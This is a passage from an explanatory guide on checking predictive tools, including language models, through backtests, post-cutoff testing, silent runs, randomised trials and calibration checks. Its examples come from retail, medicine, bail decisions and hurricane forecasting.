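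The paper proves that backtest scores alone can't separate memory from skill and fresh knowledge, however many questions the test includes. It therefore uses outside evidence, such as a second model that couldn't have memorised the answers. Suppose the tested model's squared error is 0.15 before its cutoff and 0.21 after it, while the second model's is 0.19 and 0.21 on the same questions. The tested model's error rose by 0.06 and the second model's by 0.02, so memory accounts for the 0.04 difference. The corrected score for the earlier period is 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19.

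The clean model's knowledge has to become outdated at the same rate as the tested model's. The researchers found no significant leakage in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B when they compared it with a well-matched model. When they used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo for comparison instead, the leakage estimate rose to 0.055.

Another approach is to look for a sudden drop in performance at the model's cutoff, because its memory of outcomes stops there, while fresh knowledge fades gradually. GPT-5.5's performance dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% range of 0.057 to 0.124. The researchers found no comparable drop in the other leading models, but their tests could have missed drops smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

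*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) describes a way to suppress what a model remembers. The researchers run the model on the day's financial data and again on a prompt designed to bring out its memory, then subtract part of the second result from the first before the model produces each word. In one of the five models they tested on five large companies, average backtest returns fell by 67.1%. Across 11 models, the correlation between the backtest ranking and the ranking in 2025, after the training data ended, rose from 0.779 to 0.846. The improvement is modest, and the uncorrected ranking was already fairly informative.

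Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, steer a large model with two small ones, one trained on material the large model should forget and the other on material it should keep. This made the large model much less likely to name takeovers it had memorised, but the method can become unstable if the small models use a different answer format. *TEMPO* (2026) describes training a model to rely only on evidence from before a given date, and *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes checking each claim in a forecast for knowledge from after that date. A research team can use such methods to compare models, but a food chain would find them hard to check.

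### Testing after the cutoff

The cleanest way to keep memorized outcomes from distorting a backtest is to use events that happened after the model's training ended. Its training data can't include those outcomes, so nobody has to estimate how much the model memorized.

Developers' stated cutoffs are not exact. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 about a meeting in mid-November, and it responded that it had no information. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the right date, although it could have inferred this from earlier reports. They recommend starting the test period a few months after the stated cutoff or at the model's release date, which is a firm limit as long as nobody updates the model or its instructions.

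If the model can search, its search results also have to be saved before the outcomes are known. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved results from four search services every two days for 150 open questions. When they repeated the searches after the outcomes were known, the results practically gave the answer for up to 92% of the questions, even with date filters. With the saved results, every language model they tested forecast less accurately than the prediction markets the questions came from.

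Clean tests take time, and the newest models have the fewest usable past events. The wait is short for the chain's daily orders, because the tool can run in the background for two months, saving its orders each night while managers order as before. The chain then scores both sets of orders. This also removes the risk of corrected records leaking into the test.

Backtesting is harder for the commercial director who asks a language model to choose between two brands. The model's training data probably didn't include the chain's private sales figures, but it may well have covered the heatwave, the recession or the rival's collapse that drove them. The director could remove names and dates from old cases, although Gao and colleagues warn that the model may still recall the events in subtler ways. Only decisions made since the model's release would give a clean test, and the chain may have made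 only two or three.

### An outside test of Epic's sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for hospital records, released a model that scores a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic owned the model and sold it as a finished product, but hospitals could still compare its scores with what happened to their patients.

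Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, backtested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured how often it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, known as the AUC. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. They found an AUC of 0.63, which they called "substantially worse" than the developer's own figure. Earlier research cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that, at the usual alert settings, the model caught 33% of cases and only 12% of its alerts were right.

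Much of the dispute was about what to count. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher accepts that Epic's analysis is correct under its own definition of sepsis, but objects that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which don't show precisely whether or when a patient had sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so an alert after the order can count as a success without giving the doctor any new information.

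Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. But when the researchers set the alert to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis.

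The score needed to catch that 60% was 14 in one health system and 37 in another. A hospital that copied its alert setting from elsewhere could therefore miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts, so every buyer has good reason to run its own test. Doctors in the study saw the new version's alerts and may have ordered more of the tests and treatments that define sepsis in the records, which could have affected the results. But the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the switch.

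The choice of score matters for the second version too. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran it silently in three hospitals, without local adjustment. When they counted each hospital stay once, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. That method takes a septic patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, which requires knowing when sepsis would begin. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

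### How an opaque model earned a place in hurricane forecasting

In 2025, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began working with a model from Google DeepMind that none of them could fully explain. Traditional models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere, while this one learned patterns from past weather. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry says of such models, "We don't know why they might get a forecast right," and adds that nobody knows why they get one wrong either.

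According to Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025), the center's forecasters were to evaluate the model in real time during the 2025 season. This was a better test than any backtest because the model issued each forecast before the storm arrived, so it couldn't have learned the outcome. The center's official forecasts and the traditional models were strong baselines.

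Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, reports preliminary figures for 13 storms. Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's model had an average error of 165 nautical miles in a storm's position, compared with 360 for the main American physics model. The comparison left out the European model, which has long been stronger than the American one. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reports a fuller analysis by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center. Franklin found that DeepMind's model predicted both the path and strength of storms better than all the other computer models over the whole season. Its accuracy varied from storm to storm, and the center's Wallace Hogsett said that performance over a whole season matters more than success with any one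 storm.

The next season tested the model on new storms. In September, Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that it was again the most accurate and had beaten the official forecasts of storms' paths in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October, traditional models first pointed towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. The National Hurricane Center had kept its forecast close to DeepMind's. Its director, Michael Brennan, explained in KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* that the AI models had been more consistent and had proved reliable so far.

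The center increased its reliance on DeepMind's model in stages. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report, says the center added the model to some of its blended forecasts only in 2026. Individual models can still "wildly flip" from one run to the next, so human specialists decide how to weigh them. The model's success did not count in favour of AI in general because, according to Lowry, many AI weather models remain unproven.

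Few businesses can check predictions against outcomes as reliably as hurricane forecasters can, because acting on a prediction can change the outcome. A forecast doesn't affect a hurricane's path, but a shop's sales depend partly on what it ordered, which may have been based on the prediction being checked.

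## When past records cannot show what would have happened

A planning tool recommends 130 punnets of strawberries, the shop manager orders 100, and by closing time the shelf is empty. The records show that a forecast of 80 would have been too low. They can't show whether ordering 130 would have been better than ordering 100, because nobody counted the customers who left without strawberries. The result of ordering 130 is a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened under a different decision, and even perfect records wouldn't contain it. A backtest can therefore check whether a prediction was right more readily than whether the recommended action would have been better.

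### Sales that hide demand

Suppose the shop stocks 100 punnets on each of four days, and customers want 130, 90, 120 and 80. The till records sales of 100, 90, 100 and 80, an average of 92.5, but demand averages 105. Statisticians call demand data censored when sales stop because stock has run out.

A tool fitted to these sales will forecast about 93 punnets. If the backtest also uses sales, the tool's mean absolute error will be 7.5 punnets. A tool that forecast 105, the true average demand, would have an error of 12.5 and look worse.

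Weighting the errors by cost doesn't solve the problem. The table again uses £8 for each missing unit and £2 for each wasted one, and shows the total cost over the four days.

| Daily order | Cost judged by recorded sales | Cost judged by true demand |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | £144 | £544 |
| 100 | £60 | £460 |
| 105 | £100 | £400 |
| 130 | £300 | £200 |

Judged by sales, 100 is the best possible order and 130 is the worst in the table. Judged by demand, 130 is the best.

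Refitting the tool can also make the error worse. If the shop starts ordering 93 and demand repeats, it sells 93, 90, 93 and 80, an average of 89. A tool refitted to those sales would recommend an even smaller order.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *FreshRetailNet-50K*, measured how often products were out of stock using hourly records from 898 stores of a Chinese online grocer. Restocking at 6 a.m. usually brought the share of products out of stock below 2%, but it rose to 26% by 8 p.m., so the sales records understate demand most in the evening. They estimated the missing sales from hours when products were in stock, accounting for discounts and weather, and fitted forecasts to the completed records. This cut the average underestimate of demand from 7.37% to almost nothing.

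Nobody can directly check estimates of what a product would have sold if it had not run out. Researchers tested their methods by hiding sales from hours when stock was available and seeing how well the methods filled the gaps. They matched the hidden hours to the usual pattern of shortages, but an hour when a product really sold out may have had unusually high demand. Shoppers who find no strawberries may buy raspberries instead, which makes demand for raspberries look too high.

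The food chain can at least record when each product runs out and ask the supplier how the tool treats those days. If the tool treats sales on those days like any others, a low forecasting error is no reassurance.

### Outcomes recorded only for accepted applicants

Lenders have a similar gap in their records. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. Repayment records showed whether the model would have been right to refuse a loan that an officer approved, but not whether it would have been right to approve one that an officer refused, because that loan was never made. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) gave this difficulty its name in *The Selective Labels Problem*, because past decisions select which cases have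 a known outcome, or label.

Suppose the officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of them (10%) defaulted. A tool would also have approved 600: 500 of the applicants the officers approved, of whom 30 defaulted, and 100 they refused. If none of those 100 would have defaulted, the tool's default rate would have been 5%. If all of them would have, it would have been about 22%. Because the officers' 10% falls within that range, the records can't show whether the tool is better than the officers.

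Refused applicants might not have repaid as often as similar applicants who got loans, because the loan officer may have known something that the records leave out. For example, an officer may have refused someone who looked sound on paper because his story kept changing. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that such unrecorded information makes selective labels, where outcomes are known only for some cases, harder to deal with.

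Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy, called contraction, relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose one officer approves 90 of 100 applicants, of whom 12 default, and a stricter colleague approves 70 of 100, of whom eight default. The analyst takes the lenient officer's 90 loans and removes the 20 that the tool rates as riskiest. If seven of those 20 defaulted, the remaining 70 include five defaults, compared with the strict officer's eight. The comparison uses only loans with known outcomes, but it is fair only if both officers see similar applicants, for instance because they take applications in turn. A real test would also need far more than 100 applicants per officer.

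*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this kind of reasoning to American bail decisions, where courts assigned cases to judges almost at random. Courts learn whether a defendant commits a crime while awaiting trial only if the judge releases that defendant. In the paper's simulation, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures suggest that the algorithm ranked defendants better than the judges did, but a simulation can't show what judges would do with the ranking.

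### When good care makes a risk look small

Past treatment can distort records even when every case has a recorded outcome. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. One of the models learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

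A backtest would have supported the model's prediction that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the past records showed that they did die less often. But if a hospital had used that prediction to send them home, it would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive.

The project's researchers noticed the problem because one of their methods produced readable rules. Their most accurate model was a neural network, which had probably learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they decided not to use it on patients because they couldn't tell what similar patterns it had learned. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to records of 14,199 patients from the project and found the asthma effect again. The model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, and they suspect that earlier or more intensive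 care explains these too.

A food shop's records can mislead in the same way. The shop may waste little fresh fish because staff check it twice a day and mark it down early. A tool given only the waste figures could recommend larger orders, or a manager could use those figures to justify dropping the checks. When a group looks surprisingly safe, managers can ask what staff did differently for it, and whether they would still do so if they followed the tool.

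### Running the tool silently

Somebody has to take a recommended action to find out what it leads to. Before that, a chain can more easily check whether the tool works at all by running it silently, with its output hidden from staff. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. Over six months in 2024, a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions. Clinicians couldn't see the predictions, so the predictions couldn't affect treatment.

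A silent run can reveal problems that a backtest on tidy historical files can miss. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists three things to check: whether inputs arrive reliably, whether more data are missing in real time, and whether delays or the number of alerts make the system impractical. If the sales file from shop 12 regularly arrives after the ordering deadline, a silent run will reveal it.

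But a silent run can't show what happens when people use the tool. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that such a run can't directly establish savings in workload or reporting time. In the strawberry example, the shop still stocks the manager's order, so a silent run can't show what would have happened with the tool's order.

Suppliers also use the term "silent trial" loosely. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review found that terminology for these trials in healthcare varied widely and that there was no formal guidance on running them. A buyer should therefore ask when the trial ran, how many cases it covered and how the supplier kept the output from staff.

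### Pilots and staggered roll-outs

In a pilot, a few shops act on the tool's recommendations. The chain learns, at limited cost, whether staff can use the screen, whether suppliers can deliver the new quantities and whether any order is dangerously wrong. A pilot is much weaker evidence that the tool helps. Waste may fall because summer has ended, and if head office picks its keenest managers, their shops might have improved without the tool.

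*ORPR* (2025) reports a pilot at the Chinese online retailer JD.com that shows how much the choice of comparison matters. For 30 days in September 2025, a new model controlled the stock of 331 snack products chosen by JD.com's managers. The cost of holding stock was 29.95% lower for these products than for similar products still under the old system.

They then compared both groups with the previous September, when all the products used the old system. Holding costs had risen by 3.7% for the pilot products and 22.05% for the others, a gap of 18.35 percentage points. The pilot products' costs were therefore about 15% lower than if they had risen at the same rate as the others'. The two comparisons imply that the pilot products were already cheaper to hold a year earlier. The smaller estimate is more credible, but it is accurate only if both groups' costs would otherwise have changed at the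 same rate.

The pilot also left out the cost of lost sales, because the researchers couldn't tell what customers would have bought. Holding less stock could have increased that cost, although the pilot products were in stock slightly more often.

A staggered roll-out gives a better comparison at little extra expense. The chain could introduce the tool in ten of its 40 shops each month, choosing the order by lot. In the first month, it can compare the ten shops that have the tool with 30 that don't, under the same weather and holidays. Every shop eventually gets the tool, which managers may find easier to accept, and trainers visit at most ten shops a month. By the fourth month, however, no shops remain for comparison. The comparison also loses much of its value if head office lets the most eager shops start first.

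Different starting dates also help show how the effect changes as people get used to a tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) divides the total effect into an immediate effect on first-time users and a habituation effect from repeated use. Suppose a tool cuts waste by £50 a week when managers first use it, but after six months they have stopped checking the orders, which adds £80 a week. The total effect is then £30 more waste a week, though a one-week trial would have shown a £50 reduction. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with such changes.

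Another proposal is to withdraw the tool from some users at random times. Comparing these users with people who never had the tool shows whether using it has made the users better or worse at deciding alone.

### Assigning shops or weeks at random

The strongest design assigns the tool at random and keeps a comparison group throughout. The chain could choose 20 shops at random to use the tool and leave the other 20 as they are. On average, the two groups will then be alike in everything else, including things nobody recorded, such as the managers' skill.

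The chain can compare the groups' weekly profit after waste. Lost sales lower that profit, so nobody has to estimate how many customers left empty-handed, which the records don't show. The chain should count every shop in its assigned group, even if the manager ignores the tool, because managers who choose to use it may be more diligent.

Random assignment also helps with selective labels. Suppose a court randomly chooses 1,000 cases in which judges see a risk score and another 1,000 in which they don't. Nobody knows how many defendants would offend if released without bail, but the number should be about the same in both groups, so the court can compare the groups without knowing it. If 100 released defendants offend in the group without scores and 80 in the group with scores, judges with scores must have required bail from about 20 more of the people who would have offended.

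Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues ran such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and analysed 1,891 bail hearings (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 25% when the judge had. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's ability to tell who would offend or miss a court date. This is a good reason not to treat a simulated gain as a likely result, though it doesn't refute Kleinberg and colleagues, who studied a different algorithm.

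Random assignment doesn't prevent spillover, in which the tool affects cases that are supposed to be without it. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control*, analysed two ways this happens in stock trials:

- If a shop alternates between the old and new tools, one tool inherits the stock that the other ordered. When the tools differ mainly in how high their forecasts are, the trial tends to understate the difference between them.
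- If some products use the new tool and others the old one, they may compete for the same storage. Larger orders for one group leave less room for the other, so the trial tends to overstate the difference.

When the tools differ mainly in how erratic their forecasts are, alternating between them typically overstates the benefit, while splitting the products between them causes little bias in a large trial. The proofs assume simple demand patterns and immediate delivery, but the same mechanisms also appeared in simulations based on Wang, Gu and colleagues' grocery data.

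Assigning each shop to one group for the whole trial avoids both problems within a shop, because each shop has its own shelves and leftover stock. Shops may still affect each other, since customers who find an empty shelf may walk to the next branch, and two shops may draw on the same limited delivery. The chain can reduce this spillover by putting neighbouring shops in the same group.

People also apply what they learn from recommendations to decisions made without them. A manager who sees recommendations for half of the products may start to order the others the same way. Wang and Baiocchi show that assigning a tool decision by decision gives biased results when users come to rely on it too much, grow tired of its alerts or gradually learn when to trust it.

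### A randomised trial in child protection

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a tool for social workers in a Colorado county who had to decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. Neither past outcomes nor an algorithm's accuracy could show which reports they should investigate.

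The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. The researchers randomly assigned households to a tool group or a comparison group, and teams could see scores only for the tool group. A family that came to the agency's attention again stayed in its original group, because otherwise teams would eventually have seen the scores of many comparison families. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

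The researchers measured success using hospital records from across the state. Foster care would have been a poor measure because the agency itself decides on it. Children in the tool group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated about the same share of families in both groups. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 4.6% of the time, so the evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming.

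The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as changes in a family's circumstances. A backtest of the score could not have revealed this benefit. The same workers handled both groups and may have applied what they learned from the scores to families without scores, which would have made the measured effect smaller than the true one.

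### How many shops and for how long

A trial that is too small will probably miss a useful effect. A common rule gives the number of independent observations needed in each group:

n = 16 × s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation of the result, which measures how much it varies, and d is the smallest effect worth detecting. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. Using 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect.

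Suppose weekly profit has a standard deviation of £400 across shops and weeks, and the chain would pay for the tool if it added £200 a week per shop. The rule gives 16 × 160,000 / 40,000 = 64 shop-weeks per group. Detecting an effect of £100 would take 256 shop-weeks per group, because halving the effect quadruples the number required.

With 20 shops in each group, the chain might expect to reach 64 shop-weeks in a little over three weeks. But repeated weeks from one shop are not independent. A shop beside a railway station does well every week, so its second week tells the chain less than a first week from another shop would. If a proportion r of the variance comes from lasting differences between shops, m weeks from one shop are worth only

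m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent weeks. With r at 0.5, four weeks are worth 1.6 and a whole year is worth 1.96. Twenty shops can therefore never provide the equivalent of 40 independent shop-weeks, however long the trial lasts. Grimon and Mills faced the same issue with siblings, and treated children from the same household network as related when they calculated the uncertainty.

The chain can do much better by comparing each shop with its own past. Subtracting each shop's average profit over the previous year removes the lasting differences between shops and, in this example, half of the variance. The rule then gives 16 × 80,000 / 40,000 = 32 shop-weeks per group, or two weeks with 20 shops. This assumes that good and bad weeks don't come in runs, but they often do. A two-week trial also wouldn't show how the tool performs in other seasons or once managers have grown used to it, so a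 trial of two or three months would be more useful.

Head office should fix the end date in advance. If it checks the results five times and stops at the first apparent success, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%.

The commercial director has only one decision to make about the two brands, but could test part of it first. For three months, the chain could give the premium range more shelf space and promotion in ten randomly chosen shops, and the budget range the same in ten others. The director would then know which range responded better to the extra support, but not how rivals would react to a national campaign.

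## Checking whether stated probabilities can be believed

Trials and backtests show how well a tool does over many decisions, but a manager sometimes has to judge a single forecast. Suppose a shop manager's screen gives a 50% chance that strawberries will run out today. An emergency delivery would keep the shelf full, but it costs money. To decide whether to order one, the manager needs to know how often products run out after a 50% warning.

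Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the planning tool is well calibrated, products run out after about half of its 50% warnings and about nine in ten of its 90% warnings. A single warning can't show whether the tool is well calibrated, so the chain needs many past warnings. The work is then mostly counting how often products ran out after warnings at each probability.

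### A calibration table

The chain's analyst collects 200 past warnings, groups them by the probability the tool stated, and counts how many products in each group ran out.

| Stated probability | Warnings | Ran out | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 50% | 60 | 21 | 35% |
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% |

(A real tool also states figures such as 47% or 53%. The analyst would put these in one band and compare their average with the observed rate.)

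Managers can check the tool's probabilities fairly only against warnings that nobody acted on. If they order an emergency delivery whenever the tool gives a product a 90% chance of running out, those products will rarely run out, and correct warnings will look like false alarms. A silent run, in which the tool's warnings are recorded but not shown to the people placing orders, avoids this problem.

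To get the average calibration gap, the analyst weights each row's gap by its share of the warnings: 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.095, or 9.5 percentage points. Researchers call this the expected calibration error. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it depends on how the warnings are grouped. With all 200 warnings in one group, the average stated probability is 38% and the observed rate is 30.5%, so the gap shrinks to 7.5 points. The tool has not improved; the gap is smaller because the 10% warnings were slightly too low, and in a single group they cancel part of the excess in the others.

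Some gaps are small enough to be due to chance. If the true rate behind the 10% warnings were exactly 10%, 12 or more products in 100 would run out about 30% of the time, so that row is not evidence of a fault. If the other warnings were right, the chance of 21 or fewer in 60 running out at 50% would be about 1.4%, and the chance of 28 or fewer in 40 at 90% would be less than one in 2,000. The tool therefore very probably overstates the risk in the 50% and 90% rows. These figures assume the warnings are independent, so a row drawn mostly from one week would be much weaker evidence.

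### The Brier score and recalibration

The average gap shows nothing about whether a tool can tell risky products from safe ones. The Brier score covers both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the product ran out and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower score is better. A 90% warning adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total if the product runs out and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't. The 10% row adds 12 × 0.81 + 88 × 0.01 = 10.6, the 50% row adds 60 × 0.25 = 15, and the 90% row adds 28 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81 = 10. The total is 35.6, and dividing it by the 200 forecasts gives a score of 0.178.

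Because the score squares the errors, exaggerating a probability leads to a worse (higher) score on average. If a product has a 70% chance of running out, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.25 and stating 100% gives 0.30.

The baseline is the score from stating the same figure every time. Of the 200 products, 61 ran out, so the base rate is 30.5%, and always stating it gives 0.305 × 0.695 = 0.212. The tool beats that, and its score splits into parts that show why:

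0.178 = 0.212 − 0.049 + 0.015

The 0.049 is the credit for sorting products into groups with different risks, and the 0.015 is the penalty for assigning the wrong probabilities to those groups. The penalty is calculated by squaring each row's gap and weighting it as before.

Recalibration is meant to remove that penalty. The analyst replaces each stated probability with the observed rate, so 10% becomes 12%, 50% becomes 35% and 90% becomes 70%. On the same 200 warnings, this improves the score to 0.163.

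Part of that improvement is due to chance. The analyst took the three numbers from the same outcomes used to calculate the score, so they reflect any luck in those outcomes, and no other three numbers could score better on these 200 warnings. For example, a row with only three warnings, all followed by an empty shelf, would get a stated probability of 100%.

The correction therefore needs testing on new cases. Suppose that in the next 200 warnings, 10 of 100 products run out after a 10% warning, 24 of 60 after a 50% warning and 30 of 40 after a 90% warning. The tool's original figures score 0.162 on these cases and the corrected ones score 0.156, so the correction still helps, but by 0.006 rather than the earlier 0.015. A fair comparison uses the same new warnings for both sets of figures, because scores from different months also depend on how predictable those months were.

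Recalibration adjusts a model's stated probabilities without making the model better at telling riskier cases from safer ones. If it lowers 50% to 35%, two products that were both given 50% will both get 35%, even if one is at much greater risk.

### From a probability to a decision

Suppose an emergency delivery costs £40 and prevents a loss of £100 if stock runs out. The manager should order it when the probability of running out is above 40%, because that probability multiplied by £100 is then more than the £40 cost.

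A manager who believes the tool will therefore act on the 50% warnings. Sixty deliveries cost £2,400. If 30 of the products had been about to run out, the deliveries would have saved £3,000. Only 21 were, so the deliveries saved £2,100 and the chain lost £300.

The error in the 90% warnings is larger but does no harm. Forty deliveries cost £1,600 and save £2,800, a gain of £1,200, and the manager would make the same decision at 70% as at 90%. A calibration error costs money only when it moves a warning across the threshold for acting, which depends on the costs. If a delivery cost £60, the threshold would be 60%, and the error in the 50% warnings would no longer matter.

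Sixty cases leave some doubt about the £300. The interval used earlier for hit rates puts the true rate behind the 50% warnings between about 24% and 48%, a range that includes 40%. The table is good evidence that 50% is too high, but weaker evidence that acting on those warnings loses money in the long run.

Some tools show only a red or green light. Someone has already chosen the probability at which the light changes, perhaps based on another company's costs, so the chain should ask to see the probability itself.

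### Calibrated but useless, or right only on average

A tool that stated 30.5% for every product every morning would have been perfectly calibrated over these 200 cases but useless for deciding when to order a delivery. Because 30.5% is below the 40% threshold for ordering, the manager would never have ordered a delivery and would have missed the £1,200 gain from the riskiest products.

Good calibration overall can also hide large errors in one region or product. Suppose the tool gives 100 warnings at 30%, and 30 of the products run out, so its calibration looks perfect. But 50 of the warnings came from city shops, where five products ran out, and 50 came from seaside shops, where 25 did. Managers who order deliveries only for warnings above 40% would order none. In the seaside shops, 50 deliveries would have cost £2,000 and saved £2,500.

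The remedy is to make a separate table for each group where the tool might behave differently, such as regions, product types or promotion days. The analyst should choose these groups before looking at the results. With many groups, one is likely to look bad by chance alone, and ten warnings are too few to tell much about a group.

### Do the ranges contain the outcome?

Instead of a probability, a tool may give a range, such as "demand between 86 and 134 pots, 90% range". Managers can check such ranges by counting how many contained the demand that followed. Out of 200, about 180 should, though chance alone will usually put the count anywhere from 172 to 188. If only 160 do, the tool's 90% ranges are really 80% ranges, and demand falls outside them twice as often as the chain expects.

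Two further checks matter to a shop. One is the side on which the misses fall. A manager who orders the top of a 90% range expects to run short on about one day in 20, but if all the misses are on the high side, it will be one day in ten. (Days when the shelf emptied need care here, because their sales understate demand.)

The other check is how wide the ranges are. A range from zero to 1,000 pots will always contain the outcome, but it is too wide to be useful. The chain can compare the tool's ranges with a simple baseline, such as the range that covered nine in ten of the shop's recent Tuesdays. If the tool's ranges for Tuesdays are no narrower, they add nothing to that baseline.

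Language models do badly at judging how likely a guess is to fall within a narrow range. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models by giving them a person's sex and minimum age. Each model had to guess the age at death and give the probability that its guess was within one, five, ten or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supplied the real probabilities. For guesses within one year, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, but the real chance was 9.6%. On the easier versions, the stated probabilities tended to be too low. All the models dated from 2025 or earlier.

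### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for building ranges from a tool's past errors. It works with any forecasting model, including one that nobody can read. A simple version for yoghurt takes five steps:

1. Set aside 99 recent days that the supplier did not use to fit the model.
2. Have the model forecast demand for each of those days.
3. Write down how far each forecast missed, ignoring the direction.
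4. Sort the 99 misses from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 24 pots.
5. Add and subtract that number from each new forecast. A forecast of 110 pots becomes a range from 86 to 134.

This works because, if nothing sets tomorrow apart from the other 99 days, its miss is equally likely to take any place when all 100 misses are sorted from smallest to largest. There is a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest, and in that case it is no larger than 24 pots. With n past days, the rule is to take the miss at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, which requires at least nine days.

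This guarantee assumes that tomorrow comes from the same mix of days as the 99 set aside, so that shuffling all 100 would make no difference. It does not hold if a chain sets aside days from September and uses the range in the week before Christmas, if a product's sales are climbing, or if the supplier used the 99 days to tune the model. The model does not have to be good, since a poor one produces larger misses and therefore wider ranges, and its errors do not have to follow a bell curve.

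Even where the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over the different sets of days the analyst might have set aside. With one particular set of 99 days, the share of later days inside the range could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. Setting aside more days narrows that spread.

The guarantee also averages over easy and hard days. Suppose one day in five has a promotion. If the range of plus or minus 24 pots contains demand on 97.5% of ordinary days but only 60% of promotion days, the overall figure is exactly 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the shop runs short at the worst times. The analyst can run the five steps separately for promotion days if there are enough of them to set aside. The chain should still count how often the outcome falls inside the ranges for each group in the calibration tables.

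### Tone, confidence and probability

When a language model tells the commercial director that it is "highly confident" in the premium brand, the director learns about its tone but can't check the claim, because the phrase doesn't specify how often the model should be right. A stated probability of 90% can be checked, but it may have no more basis than the phrase.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model's stated confidence is just more generated text, since training on human writing teaches a model what certainty sounds like but not how often certain people turn out to be correct. The paper advocates a different kind of model built for numerical data, so its criticism may be one-sided, but it acknowledges that developers can add calibration from outside, through new data or a conformal method.

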